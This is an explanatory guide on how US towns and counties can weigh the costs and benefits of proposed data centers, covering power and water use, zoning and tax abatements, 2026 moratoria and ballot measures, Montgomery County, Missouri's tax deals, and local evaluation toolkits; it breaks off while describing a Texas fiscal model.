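# How Communities Can Weigh the Costs and Benefits of a Proposed Data Center

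## What a data center is and how a town decides on one

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, housing computers that store, process and transmit information for users elsewhere. It contains servers, storage systems and networking equipment, as Byrne (2026) explains in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, as well as the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Nearly all the electricity a server draws becomes heat, so the cooling must run whenever the servers do. Most large sites also keep standby generators, usually diesel, in case the grid fails.

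In the United States, towns, cities and counties largely decide whether a data center goes ahead, because they control land use. A developer presents figures for investment and jobs. Officials must then judge what the project would bring in after tax breaks, how much electricity, water and land it would use, and which costs the public would bear if it shrank or closed. Few of them have the staff to do this. In Route Fifty's *Iowa academics launch tool to help localities weigh proposed data centers*, Jennifer Terry of the University of Iowa's law school says that Iowa has about 1,000 communities, some 900 of them very small, and that they lack the finance experts, attorneys and engineers to review data center agreements.

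### Types, megawatts and PUE

A hyperscale data center is a large facility that a cloud or AI company builds for its own computing. The owner of a colocation data center rents space and power to other companies, which bring their own servers. The difference matters to a town mainly because it affects who is responsible for keeping the promises made about the project. A hyperscale company owns both the building and the servers, but colocation tenants own their servers, pay any tax on them and can remove them when a lease ends. Some projects have features of both types. For example, a developer may build a whole campus and lease all of it to one AI company.

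Local law has no settled definition of a data center. *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments from the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organization, found that some ordinances define one by floor area and others by a threshold of water or electricity use.

A data center's size is usually measured by its electric power demand. In Graves (2026), *Humphrey School and Law School Experts Help Cities Navigate Data Center Decisions*, James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, puts the peak demand of a typical hyperscale site at 50 to 300 megawatts. Coleman's rule of thumb is that one megawatt supplies about 1,000 people, so the smallest of those sites would use roughly as much electricity as a city of 50,000. Coleman calls the comparison imperfect, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

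A developer's megawatt figure can mean different things, though. The IT load is the power that the computing equipment alone draws. The site as a whole draws more, and power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio between the two, normally taken over a year:

PUE = total electricity the facility uses ÷ electricity its computing equipment uses

A data center with an IT load of 50 megawatts and a PUE of 1.2 draws 50 × 1.2 = 60 megawatts. The extra 10 megawatts go mainly to cooling and to losses in the power equipment. At full load for all 8,760 hours of a year, the site would use about 526,000 megawatt-hours. If "50 megawatts" instead describes the whole site, the IT load is only about 42 megawatts. By Coleman's rule, the 10-megawatt difference between a 60-megawatt site and a 50-megawatt site equals the demand of 10,000 people, so a town may want to ask whether the application gives the IT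 load or the demand of the whole site.

A data center with a low PUE can still have a large electricity bill. A campus with 300 megawatts of IT load and an excellent PUE of 1.1 draws 330 megawatts. PUE also leaves out water use, and designers can often lower PUE by cooling with evaporating water instead of electric chillers. Coleman notes that some designs use less water and more electricity, and others do the opposite.

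### From the land option to the water contract

A proposal usually starts with a land option, in which the developer pays a landowner a fee to hold a parcel for it at an agreed price for a set time. This is a private deal that no public body approves or has a general right to see, though county land records may show it if the parties choose to record it. The buyer's name often doesn't identify the developer, since developers tend to work through a limited liability company that exists only for the one project. Around the same time, the developer asks the electric utility how much power it can deliver to the site and when, so the utility may know about a project well before the council does.

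Before sharing details, developers commonly ask officials to sign a confidentiality agreement (also called a non-disclosure agreement), which bars them from revealing information such as the company's name or plans. In Virginia, 25 of 31 communities with data centers had signed one, according to an academic's count cited in *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* (LeRoy, 2026). LeRoy, who directs Good Jobs First, a watchdog group critical of development subsidies, wants states to ban these agreements. LeRoy also wants them to require 90 days' notice of a project, at least three public hearings in that time, and an unredacted application naming the company that will actually use the site.

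Those are proposals, and in most places the mayor, manager or council still decides whether to sign. They can refuse. They can also insist on an agreement that protects real trade secrets but lets them publish the end user's name and the demand for power and water, or one that expires the day the developer files an application. Residents can use public-records law to obtain signed agreements, as the Federation of American Scientists did for a comparison of ten, but a signed agreement is little help to a resident who wanted to weigh the proposal beforehand.

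The town's or county's main decision is over zoning. If the code already allows data centers on the site "by right", staff can only check the plans against written standards, and there may be no hearing. If it doesn't, the developer needs either a rezoning, which changes the rules for the land, or a special permit, which allows one particular use with conditions. Typically, a planning commission reviews the request and makes a recommendation, and the elected council or county board makes the final decision, although some places leave special permits to an appointed board. Local officials can demand the most from the developer during this review, including the full size of the campus once built, noise and traffic studies, the number of generators, the cooling design, and the expected water use. They can also write the answers into the approval as conditions.

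Tax negotiations often run alongside the zoning case. For tax purposes, land and buildings are real property, and movable equipment such as servers is personal property. Some states tax both, and some exempt most equipment. The difference matters a great deal for a data center, where the equipment can cost more than the building. An abatement is a cut in property tax for a set number of years. In Texas, a local taxing unit may exempt all or part of the increase in a property's value for up to ten years. A payment in lieu of taxes is a negotiated sum that the company pays in place of some or all of the tax it no longer owes. The Federation of American Scientists gives a simple test for such trades. If an abatement saves the developer $90 a year for ten years, a community fund needs at least $900 for the local government to break even.

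Several bodies have a stake in that deal. The assessor values the property, and the county, the town and the school district each levy their own tax on it. A city or county can usually grant an abatement. Whether the school district gets a say over its own share depends on the state, and in some places it loses revenue through another body's vote. The state may have already decided part of the deal. Kansas, for example, passed a law in 2025 that exempts data centers costing more than $250 million from both state and local sales tax for 20 years. Before they vote, the local bodies can insist on a year-by-year schedule of the investment, split into real and personal property, with the name of whoever will own the servers.

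A town has much less power over the electricity contract. The developer signs it with the utility. A state commission regulates the rates and terms if the utility is investor-owned, while a rural cooperative has its own board. The council has direct control only where the city owns the electric utility. For this reason, utility decisions can be "somewhat opaque" to cities, as Coleman says in Graves. The utility can require a demand forecast and proof that the developer controls the land and has the money, and the commission can demand the utility's own figures. A town can ask to take part in the commission's case. It can also withhold zoning approval until it sees in writing how much power the utility has agreed to supply and what new lines or substations that would require.

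Water is different because most cities run their own supply. Elsewhere a water district or private company does, and a developer who wants to drill wells may need a state permit instead. The water utility can ask how much water the data center will use on the hottest day and over the year, where the water will come from, and how much wastewater it will produce and of what quality. The utility also needs a way to check the answers later. Water utilities and environmental advocates told the Federation of American Scientists that there is no standard facility-level reporting for comparing actual use with what a developer promised at permitting. To make that comparison possible, a contract can require a meter and published readings.

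State environmental regulators are also involved, mainly through permits for air pollution from generators and stormwater runoff from the construction site.

None of this happens in a neat order, and a town that handles each request as it comes can give up its best leverage early. Once the council has rezoned the land without conditions, the developer has the main thing it needed from the town. One local official told the Federation that a community should decide whether, where and on what terms it wants data centers before negotiating with any developer. In 2026 many places found that they were too late to do this, and stopped the process to catch up.

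### Pauses, bans and ballots in 2026

The Federation of American Scientists reviewed 42 local data center measures from 24 states. One dates from 2022, two from 2024, six from 2025 and 33 from 2026, although one of the 33, in Boulder City, Nevada, was still awaiting a vote. The organization compiled the list during its own research and does not call it exhaustive, so the numbers are better evidence that such measures are becoming more common than of exactly how fast.

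Fourteen of the 42 were moratoria, temporary halts on new projects. Seattle's runs through June 2027; Minneapolis chose six months and exempted part of downtown. Officials everywhere gave almost the same reason: their zoning code did not yet cover data centers, and they needed time to study the effects on water, noise, energy and property values before writing permanent rules. Another 23 were zoning ordinances, which often followed a moratorium. Many classed data centers as industrial or required a special permit, so projects that staff might once have approved on their own now went to a public hearing.

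Some voters went further than their councils. On June 2, Monterey Park, California, passed Measure NDC with 86% of the vote, which permanently bans data centers in the city. The Federation describes it as the first such ban in the country to come from voters. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% backed a rule requiring voter approval of any tax incentive for a data center developer. Voters do not always have this option. Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, sought a referendum on a 2,614-acre data center zone, but the state's supreme court blocked it, ruling that zoning ordinances there are not subject to referendum.

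The largest set of votes came in the midterm elections on November 3. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and that all but one of the results went against data centers. Conneaut and Defiance, in Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which covers all of Coleman's hyperscale range. Granville and Urbana banned all data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for industrial projects. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, lists six more local measures decided earlier in the year and three still to come.

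The places behind the 40-out-of-41 result aren't a representative sample of American towns. When Byrne counted the measures in September, 82% of them had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, so opponents were already organized in most of the places that voted. A poll is a better guide to general opinion, and in October a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. Neither the votes nor the poll shows whether a given project would leave its town better or worse off.

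States acted as well. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an order suspending state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year while the state writes rules for them. *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, from her office, describes the pause as the first such measure in the nation. The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium, but Hochul chose to act by executive order, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026).

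Reports that Texas "has a moratorium" are now partly out of date. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for new data centers to connect to the state's grid, pending an audit of the projects by the grid operator, ERCOT. About 300 large data centers faced possible delay, though many other projects fell outside the order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). On September 21 Abbott extended the halt to state environmental permits, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. The permit halt ended in mid-November, when the governor's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the agency resumed reviewing permits, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a Texas Tribune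 story in The Gilmer Mirror. The August halt on grid connections was a separate order, meant to last until the audit was complete, and ERCOT is not due to report its full findings until December 10.

By then Abbott had lost the election. The winner, Gina Hinojosa, promised during the campaign to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). So a developer with a Texas site could see permits stop, restart and stop again within half a year.

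The Texas audit covers each project's electricity, water, owners, tax breaks and effect on the community, which is close to what a county would want to know before voting. ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects by early November. When the permits resumed, the advocacy group Public Citizen complained that nobody had yet shared the results with the communities concerned.

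## What a cost-benefit evaluation counts, and for whom

Even with a complete set of answers like the one Texas gathered, a county can't decide whether to approve a project until someone chooses which gains and losses to count, whose to count, and what to compare them with. Consultants and officials offer three kinds of study for this, often under similar names, and the three can give very different impressions of the same data center.

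### The example campus

The example here is a hypothetical hyperscale data center campus that a company wants to build in a rural county. Its figures are round numbers for easy arithmetic and do not describe a real site.

| Feature | Assumption |
|---|---|
| IT load | 100 megawatts |
| PUE | 1.25 |
| Average use | 80% of full load |
| Buildings | $1 billion |
| Servers | $2.5 billion, replaced every five years |
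| Land | 300 acres |
| Permanent posts | 60 |
| County | 20,000 households |
| Property tax rate | 1% of value a year |
| Period | 20 years |
| Discount rate | 4% a year |

All amounts are in today's prices, so the 4% comes on top of inflation. At full load the campus would draw 100 × 1.25 = 125 megawatts. At 80% average use it would draw 100 megawatts, or 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. The company would buy servers at opening and in years 5, 10 and 15, for a total of $10 billion, ten times the cost of the buildings.

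### Three studies of one project

An economic impact study adds up the activity that a project brings to an area. The analyst starts with the company's own spending and hiring, then applies multipliers to estimate further sales and jobs at suppliers and shops. The total is gross, meaning the analyst doesn't subtract what the same workers and land would have produced anyway. The study also counts spending itself as a benefit, so the example campus's reported impact would go up if its buildings ran 30% over budget. Official announcements tend to use gross figures too. The Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Amazon Investing $10 Billion in Montgomery County* puts the investment in its title, although a large part of any such sum pays for servers made elsewhere.

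A fiscal impact study covers the money one government takes in and spends. A place with a county, a town and a school district needs a separate study for each, because a deal can help the county and hurt the school district. These studies leave out anything that never passes through a public budget, including residents' wages and a neighbor's lost sleep.

A cost-benefit analysis compares all the gains and losses from a decision with what would happen otherwise. It includes the budget effects as well as effects on household income, electricity bills, water, noise and land. A job counts only to the extent that it leaves the worker better off. If a resident leaves a $60,000 job for an $80,000 one at the data center, the gain is about $20,000 a year.

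Suppose the county spends $5 million on a road to the example campus. An economic impact study counts that spending as extra activity, the county's fiscal impact study counts it as an outlay, and a cost-benefit analysis counts it as a cost, offset by whatever time the road saves other drivers.

A school board planning its budget needs the fiscal study, and a chamber of commerce may reasonably want the economic one. A cost-benefit analysis is meant to assess whether residents would be better off. RTI International, a research institute that offers such analyses to companies and communities, proposes weighing long-term jobs and tax revenue against infrastructure upgrades and possible increases in utility rates.

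### Whose gains, and compared with what

Before adding anything up, an analyst has to decide who has standing, meaning whose gains and losses count. The choice matters most for taxes. A tax payment is a transfer: it moves money from one party to another without creating or using up anything. If the county forgives the example campus $1 million in tax, county residents lose $1 million and the company's owners gain it. Side effects aside, the gain and loss cancel out in an analysis of the whole country, but an analysis of the county alone includes only the loss.

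County boards normally count only effects on their own residents, who elected them, so tax paid by an outside company counts as a real gain. But this count leaves out households elsewhere on the same electric grid, whose bills may rise, and people in the next county who draw on the same aquifer. It also leaves out the data center's customers, who may benefit more than anyone. A workable compromise is to total the effects on residents and list the larger effects on outsiders separately.

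The counterfactual is what would happen to the site, the budget and the local economy without the project. It may differ from current conditions. A field might remain a field, or someone might build a warehouse there in three years. The company might also come without the tax break it is asking for. The but-for share is the probability that it comes only because of the break. Ireland's industrial development agencies, which have used cost-benefit analysis since the late 1970s, formally account for the counterfactual. Forfás' *The Economic Appraisal System for Projects Seeking Support* describes how they take conservative projections of a project's benefits and costs, assess what proportion of the benefits is new to the economy, and calculate the net gain.

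A project with a positive total can still impose large losses on some households. If the example campus brings the county $10 million a year, or $500 per household, but its noise does $10,000 a year of harm to each of 200 nearby households, the county gains $8 million a year overall while each of those households loses a net $9,500. The project passes the usual economic test (the Kaldor–Hicks test) because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but the test doesn't require them to do so. A board that cares about distribution needs a list of who gains and who loses next to the total, and can make compensation a condition of approval.

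Then there is timing. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in 2046, since the county could use it now to repay debt or earn interest. Discounting converts each year's amount to its value today:

Present value = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate, and Σ means adding up all years of the period. At 4%, a dollar next year counts as 96 cents and a dollar in year 20 as 46 cents. If the buildings of the example campus kept their full taxable value, the 1% tax on them would bring in $10 million a year. Over 20 years, that adds up to $200 million, but the present value is $136 million at a 4% discount rate and $106 million at 7%.

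A high discount rate makes a project look better if its benefits come early and its costs come late, and the cost of dealing with an abandoned site comes last. A simple precaution is to repeat the calculation at two or three rates and see whether the net benefit changes sign.

### What Missouri's law requires

Missouri is a good test of these definitions because its local governments must analyze "costs and benefits" before they grant a common kind of tax break. The City of Independence's *Nebius Data Center FAQs* explain that Chapter 100 of the state's statutes lets cities and counties issue industrial development bonds to finance commercial facilities and equipment. The county takes title to a company's servers, which removes them from the tax roll, and leases them back to the company, whose lease payments cover the bonds.

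The size of the bond issue is therefore a poor measure of the cost to the public. In Montgomery County, a rural county 80 miles west of St. Louis, the bond issue is up to $100 billion for a Google data center, and Sun Times News' *Citizens group files lawsuit to halt construction of data center* gives $35 billion for an Amazon one. No taxpayer money repays either. The public cost is the tax forgone, which can also be very large. KCUR (2026) reported that Independence, near Kansas City, granted the computing company Nebius a 90% abatement worth $6.26 billion over 20 years.

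The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Section 100.050 Approval of plan by governing body of municipality* (2019) requires the plan for a bond-financed project to include an analysis of its costs and benefits "on each school district, community college district, ambulance district", fire protection district, county or city. The plan must also estimate the property's assessed value before and after development and identify any payments in lieu of taxes. The list of who is affected covers only public bodies and leaves out residents, electricity customers and owners of private wells. A county could read "county" to include everyone who lives there, and the section doesn't forbid a wider study, but fiscal impact studies would seem to satisfy it.

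Section 100.050 also doesn't require a description of what would happen without the project, set a discount rate, or specify who does the work. Missouri is stricter elsewhere. For certain publicly aided development plans, the Missouri Revised Statutes (2019) require a cost-benefit analysis that shows the economy without the project and includes a fiscal impact study. For state tax credit programs, the Missouri Revised Statutes (2017) assign the work to the state auditor. Even the notice requirement in Chapter 100 follows the same narrow idea of standing. According to the text at FindLaw, a municipality must notify the county and the taxing districts at least 20 days before it approves a plan.

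### Montgomery County's two analyses

Montgomery County has used Chapter 100 twice, for an Amazon campus and a Google campus on opposite sides of Interstate 70. The main Amazon figures come from an analysis that the public finance law firm Gilmore & Bell prepared for the county, as reported in Gray's *Billion-dollar tax break for Amazon?* The Google figures come from ABC 17 News' *Montgomery County Commissioner defends Google data center amid pushback, concerns* (2026) and KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center*. All the figures are 25-year totals.

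| | Amazon, smallest build-out | Amazon, largest build-out | Google, low | Google, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment tax forgiven | $244 million | $982 million | $1.62 billion | $2.19 billion |
| Payments in lieu of taxes | $75 million | $309 million | $1.05 billion | $1.42 billion |
| Real property tax | $327 million | $1.554 billion | no abatement | no abatement |

On these figures, Amazon would pay about 24% of the tax it would otherwise owe on its equipment. With real property tax included, it would pay 62% to 65% of what it would owe without the deal. *Google data center plan raises tax, transparency questions in rural Missouri* (Quinn, 2026) puts Amazon's share at less than half, which is true only of the equipment tax. Google would pay about 39% of its equipment tax, because most districts would get 30% of what they would otherwise receive, while the ambulance and fire districts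 would get the full amount.

The county did have a baseline of sorts, in which nothing changes on the Amazon parcels. Those parcels yield about $8,000 a year in tax, or $200,000 over 25 years, according to The Missouri Times' *AWS new facilities near New Florence will double tax revenue*. Compared with that baseline, the smallest Amazon build-out gains local taxing bodies about $402 million. If Amazon would have built the same campus without the deal and paid full tax, the deal costs them $244 million. Both results follow from the same analysis and are arithmetically correct, but they differ because they assume different things about what would have happened without the deal.

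The choice between them depends on what the commissioners were deciding. According to KBIA's *Montgomery County Commission approves Amazon data center tax incentive framework*, their vote in December 2025 approved the tax framework and the analysis but didn't authorize construction. For a vote on a tax break, the relevant comparison is with what Amazon would have done without the break, and unchanged farmland is only one possibility. County officials argued that Amazon would pay more in taxes ($402 million) than it received in benefits ($244 million). That is true, but it would also be true if Amazon had been willing to build at the full tax rate.

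Presiding Commissioner Ryan Poston offered another baseline for Google. The site is in an enterprise zone, where, he told KBIA, a company could have had all of its real estate tax abated. Under the negotiated deal, Google pays all of that tax and gets 70% off its equipment tax for most districts. If Google would have come on the enterprise-zone terms, the county should compare the two packages year by year, weighing the $1.62–2.19 billion in forgiven equipment tax against the real estate tax on $13.4 billion of improvements.

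Both campuses stand on a 5,000-acre industrial site that the county prepared with a $5 million grant from federal pandemic funds. That money is a sunk cost because the county can't recover it whatever it decides, so it belongs in a review of the whole policy and not in the choice about Amazon or Google. Without the data centers, a different employer might eventually have taken some of the land, but Gray's report suggests a slow pace. It describes a shingle manufacturer and a potato chip factory as the county's biggest economic boosts in about a decade.

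The $327 million total appears to count a dollar in 2052 as much as one in 2028, which looks like a weakness. The Missouri Times gives real estate tax of just over $13 million a year for the smallest Amazon build-out, and 25 times that is almost exactly the total. Discounted at 4% to the year before the payments begin, the total would be worth about $204 million. Discounting would also shrink the payments in lieu of taxes, because Amazon pays its highest percentage last. ABC 17 News' *Montgomery County Commission approves framework for Amazon tax incentives* (2025) lists payments of $3 million a year from 2028 to 2032, then 5% of the equipment tax for ten years, then 25% for another ten.

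The timing of Google's investment is unclear. ABC 17 News reports $56 billion to $87.5 billion of equipment from 2026 to 2029. KBIA reports that Google could invest at most $87.5 billion over the project's life, with about $24.5 billion in the first phase. Servers lose taxable value quickly, so the two schedules would produce different amounts of tax revenue in a given year.

Preserve Montgomery County, a residents' group, raised a related objection when it sued over the Amazon deal in February 2026. My Leader Paper's *Two huge data center projects in Montgomery County are dividing the community* reports the group's claim that the county ignored inflation between 2028 and 2052. The objection is strongest for payments fixed in dollars. Google has promised yearly community payments of $5 million, according to ABC 17 News, or $10 million for 20 years, according to Quinn. At 3% inflation, a $5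 million payment that never rises would buy only about $2.8 million worth of goods at today's prices in year 20. Payments set as a percentage of tax would tend to keep up better, because equipment prices and assessments can rise too.

### Costs outside the tax columns

The figures these outlets reported from the two analyses cover investment, tax and payments. They don't include what the campuses would cost the public bodies in services, which even a fiscal impact study should estimate. Supporters say this cost is small. Stokes, in *Data Centers Can Bring Their Own Tax Cuts*, points out that data centers have no children who need teachers, and that the county's assessed valuation was only $315 million in 2025. This is a fair argument about the long run, but Google's project alone is expected to employ more than 2,000 people during two to three years of construction. They will use roads, ambulances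 and perhaps rental housing in a county with an $11 million budget.

Some effects on people don't appear in budgets. Amazon expects its 17 buildings to use about 50 million gallons of water a year from wells on the site. In a letter that Amazon sent to the county, an engineering firm concluded that the aquifer refills fast enough. A cost-benefit analysis would give the owners of nearby wells standing and put a value on the risk that the firm is wrong. It would also count the effects on electricity customers, people who live within earshot, and people who value the farmland for more than the $8,000 it provides in tax.

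Some of the items missing from an evaluation are benefits. Amazon plans to donate the water system it builds to the local water district, according to Site Selection's *Missouri Time to Update the Map*. The gift could help extend service to other residents, but the district would presumably also take on the system's upkeep.

One cost without a price is the loss of the county's ability to respond to new information. Gray found that the county's agreement with NorthPoint, the developer of the Amazon site, locks in the zoning, permitting, road and sound rules in force when the county issues the first construction permit. If the campus turns out louder than expected, the county can't tighten the sound limit for it. The more uncertainty there is about the project, the greater this loss.

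The revenue would also be unevenly spread. According to projections in The Missouri Times' *AWS could generate millions annually for Montgomery County*, schools would get about $9.3 million of the roughly $15 million a year in the smallest Amazon scenario, and the county government about $550,000. Most of the money at stake in the tax break the commissioners granted therefore belonged to the school district, although its superintendent spoke in favor of the deal. Households would gain if the districts used the revenue to cut tax rates or improve services, but the projections don't show which they would do. As for jobs, the area's state representative, Jeff Myers, told Quinn that most constituents would still need to travel east for work.

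Residents had to pay to check any of this. One of them, Brenda Buechele, had spent more than $2,000 on public records about the two sites by June (KXCV, 2026). In September a judge dismissed the state as a defendant in the residents' lawsuit over the Montgomery County data centers (Shiner, 2026) but let their challenge continue (Columbia Missourian, 2026). A month later Amazon told the commissioners that it plans up to 15 more buildings on as many as 890 acres at a separate site (Houston, 2026), while the largest case in the 2025 analysis had 17 buildings.

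## The toolkits and what each one asks or calculates

A county that wants a fuller account than Montgomery County's can now build on existing guides. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, August 2026) drew on 17 public guides from governments, researchers and advocacy groups, and more have appeared since. Most are questions for officials to ask a developer, a utility or themselves. A few are calculators that use a project's size to produce estimates in dollars, megawatt-hours and gallons.

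An official can work through a list of questions and still not know how to weigh the answers. A calculator gives a result within minutes, but that result may depend on assumptions that nobody on the council has examined.

### Lists of questions

The Hubbell Environmental Law Initiative's *Iowa Data Center Decision Tool* is a web page of questions in six groups: community views, planning and zoning, water, energy, incentives, and construction. The initiative, part of the University of Iowa's law school, wrote the tool with a program at the university's business school. Contributors included the state's associations of counties and cities, the Cedar Rapids water utility and several local planning departments. The Hubbell Environmental Law Initiative (2026) called the tool "intentionally neutral" when releasing it in July.

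An official starts with general questions that suit a town with no proposal yet. The water questions cover the source, the cooling strategy, and the amount needed on an average day, on the busiest day and over the year. If a developer is already in talks with the town, the official moves on to a second set, which includes whether the utility agreement sets out what happens in a drought and whether the development agreement will still bind the owner if the project is sold, delayed or only partly built. The answers may lead to an action, such as a zoning change, a condition on the site plan, a road agreement, an outside technical review or a temporary moratorium.

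The tool has no thresholds for judging the answers. For example, it includes a question about water demand on the busiest day, but doesn't specify what share of the treatment plant's spare capacity would be too much. The Hubbell Environmental Law Initiative hopes to produce a "Version 2.0" guidebook on how to deal with the answers, and expects to publish a white paper on Iowa data centers in December.

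The initiative suggests that the developer should "ideally" pay for outside studies of water, energy and economic effects. This helps a town with no money for consultants, but the study may end if the developer loses interest. The Great Plains Institute's *Aligning Data Centers with Sustainability Goals*, a playbook for local governments, describes a case in Linn County, Iowa, where Google agreed to fund a $500,000 study of the county's long-term water supply. After the county passed its data center ordinance, Google withdrew its proposal and tried to have the city of Palo annex the site instead. The study was tied to the proposal, so it is not going ahead. A county could avoid this by collecting the money as a deposit before the study begins.

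A longer list comes from Penn State Extension, the outreach arm of Pennsylvania's land-grant university. North Dakota State University (NDSU) adapted it as *Data Centers* (2026), and its extension service says the guide isn't meant to advocate for or oppose any project. Many of the guide's questions ask for the same figure over years 0–5, 6–10, 11–20, and 21 onward, so a developer who answers them has to describe more than the first building. Its questions about economic impact reports include whether the report separates gross economic impact from net fiscal impact, whether it allows for workers who commute from outside the area, and what the net fiscal impact is over 5, 10, 20 and 30 years.

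The NDSU guide has more than 100 questions, which is a lot for a town with one part-time clerk to work through. The guide came from Pennsylvania, and a few questions still refer to tax programs there that don't exist in North Dakota. A small town would probably do better to choose the 15 or 20 questions whose answers could change its vote or the terms it sets, and insist on written answers.

*Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026) bases its list on private roundtables and interviews with more than 150 people. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank where most of the report's authors work, held them between February and June. JPMorganChase is among the funders. The report breaks down 120 of the participants by sector, including 22 from the power sector, 17 environmental and community advocates, 15 people who worked in data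 centers or AI, and only 6 from local government.

The project aims to reconcile local concerns with the national interest in AI, and it starts from the premise that projects with public support should go ahead. That probably explains why it includes a question missing from the Iowa tool: "What is the opportunity cost of rejecting a proposed project?" The question is fair, because rejecting a data center can also be a costly mistake. A county should ask it alongside the NDSU guide's question about the opportunity cost of approval, which is whether the data center would rule out other economic uses of the land.

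*25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026) is a checklist from the Urban Institute, a research organization, for places that have paused approvals or are about to see construction start. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, published a guide in May to help officials recognize a data center application. Jackson and Bernard list warning signs of such an application, including vague descriptions such as "technology park", a large parcel, high demand for water and power, and early contact with economic development groups.

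None of these lists is binding, but a local government can write one into law. According to Smart Cities Dive, the data center ordinance in Anchorage, Alaska, includes questions for planning commissioners to check whether an applicant has coordinated with the water, sewer and electric utilities. Linn County's ordinance goes further and requires a water study from every applicant.

### Guides for towns that want to prepare

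The Minnesota toolkit began in December 2024, when a power company told city staff in the southeast of the state about data center inquiries in the region and the economic opportunities they could bring. Al Roder, the city administrator of Byron, then asked the University of Minnesota's extension service what the trade-offs in water and energy would be, and nobody had an answer ready. Harrington, Coleman and colleagues (2026) spent a year on the question with Byron, two neighboring cities and the Freshwater Society, a water conservation nonprofit, for *Data Centers, Water, and Energy*. A grant from the university's Institute on the Environment paid for the work.

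The toolkit is based on local and national interviews, a review of state and city policy, and workshops that tested its materials. It explains how electricity and water regulation work in Minnesota, then presents guiding questions, followed by advice on writing local code, including definitions of a data center, noise standards and site restoration. The Freshwater Society had already published its own questions for judging large water users, in *Data Center Best Practices* (2026).

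The team doesn't recommend whether a city should approve a data center. Harrington told Graves that the toolkit can help with the "knowledge and power imbalances" between cities and developers. That aim favors the city in a negotiation.

The Great Plains Institute's playbook has the narrower goal of protecting local targets for emissions, water conservation and other sustainability measures. It covers four local government powers: planning and zoning, agreements with the developer, impact studies, and coordination with utilities, the state and neighbors. It also advises officials to find out early what their state lets them do. Communities in Virginia can tax data center equipment, for instance, but those in Ohio and Illinois can't, so a revenue forecast copied from Virginia would include taxes that a town in Ohio can't collect.

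Coordination among municipalities matters because a developer can move to the next town. Dane County, Wisconsin, created a committee of its towns, cities and villages in 2025, after a developer proposed shifting land from one municipality to another for a large data center. The committee meets monthly and costs the county little more than members' mileage and daily allowances.

Two other research guides aim to help communities before they negotiate. *New Data Centers Report Provides Guidance on Navigating AI Boom* (McGeehan, 2026) announced a guide from the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy that covers effects on land and water and includes a framework for setting local priorities. The Federation of American Scientists' guide includes an analysis of eight signed community benefits agreements, so officials can see what other communities got.

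### DataCenterAtlas.org

DataCenterAtlas.org estimates property tax, electricity use, water use and jobs for a data center in a chosen county. The Substack author rickecon, in *Introducing DataCenterAtlas.org*, explains the method, and the code and data are public. The user picks a state and a county, sets a size between 0.9 and 2,000 megawatts, and moves a slider for the share of property tax that the data center is excused from paying. The slider starts at 50%. In simplified form, the calculation is:

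Annual property tax = market value × effective tax rate × (1 − exempt share)

Since developers usually announce megawatts and not market value, the tool has to estimate the value. For sites above 95 megawatts it uses a straight line:

Market value in billions of dollars = 0.01002 × megawatts − 0.35

Each extra megawatt therefore adds about $10 million to the estimated value. For a proposed 1,500-megawatt data center in Box Elder County, Utah, the line gives $14.7 billion. With a 75% exemption, the tool estimates annual property tax at $37.1 million. It also estimates that the data center would use 9.86 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, the same amount as 1.3 aluminum smelters, and 521 million gallons of water, the same amount as 13 golf courses.

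Rickecon calculates that the $37.1 million equals 49% of the county government's budget. This overstates the benefit to the county government, which would get only part of the money, because the tool's tax rate combines county, municipal and special district rates. The rate is also a simple average across all the county's tax areas, regardless of their size. A community considering a specific site would get a better estimate by using that site's rate and splitting the result by taxing body.

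The market values, on the other hand, could be too low. The line comes from only 11 data centers, and $10 million per megawatt is about what it costs to build a data center before any servers go in. For the 125-megawatt example campus, the line gives a value of about $900 million, although the buildings and first servers cost $3.5 billion. Servers lose taxable value quickly, which would explain part of the gap, but the tool may underestimate revenue in states that tax new equipment in full.

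The water estimate depends on a single number, Rickecon's assumption of 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, which is based on newer cooling designs. Rickecon calls the result an upper bound, but it can hardly be one. The national average cited in the same article is more than twice as high, at 0.45 to 0.48 liters. The estimate is also 16% below the roughly 619 million gallons a year requested in the Box Elder project's first water application, although that request may include some headroom.

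### The CityBase model for Texas cities

CityBase.Net's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Model* is more detailed. It produces a 20-year fiscal impact study for one city government. A user goes through roughly these steps:

1. Describe the project. The default is 100 megawatts, $1.13 billion of construction and 30 permanent jobs.
2. Enter the city's capacity for water and other services, and how much of it residents already use. The model shows what the data center would leave. CityBase treats anything under 20% of water capacity as a problem to solve before approval.
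3. Choose a tax deal. The three ready-made options are no abatement; 50% off real property and 75% off equipment for ten years; and 80% and 90% off for 15 years.
4. Read the results, which include yearly revenue and cost, the present value of the total at a 4% discount rate, the value of the tax given up, and the year in which the city breaks even.

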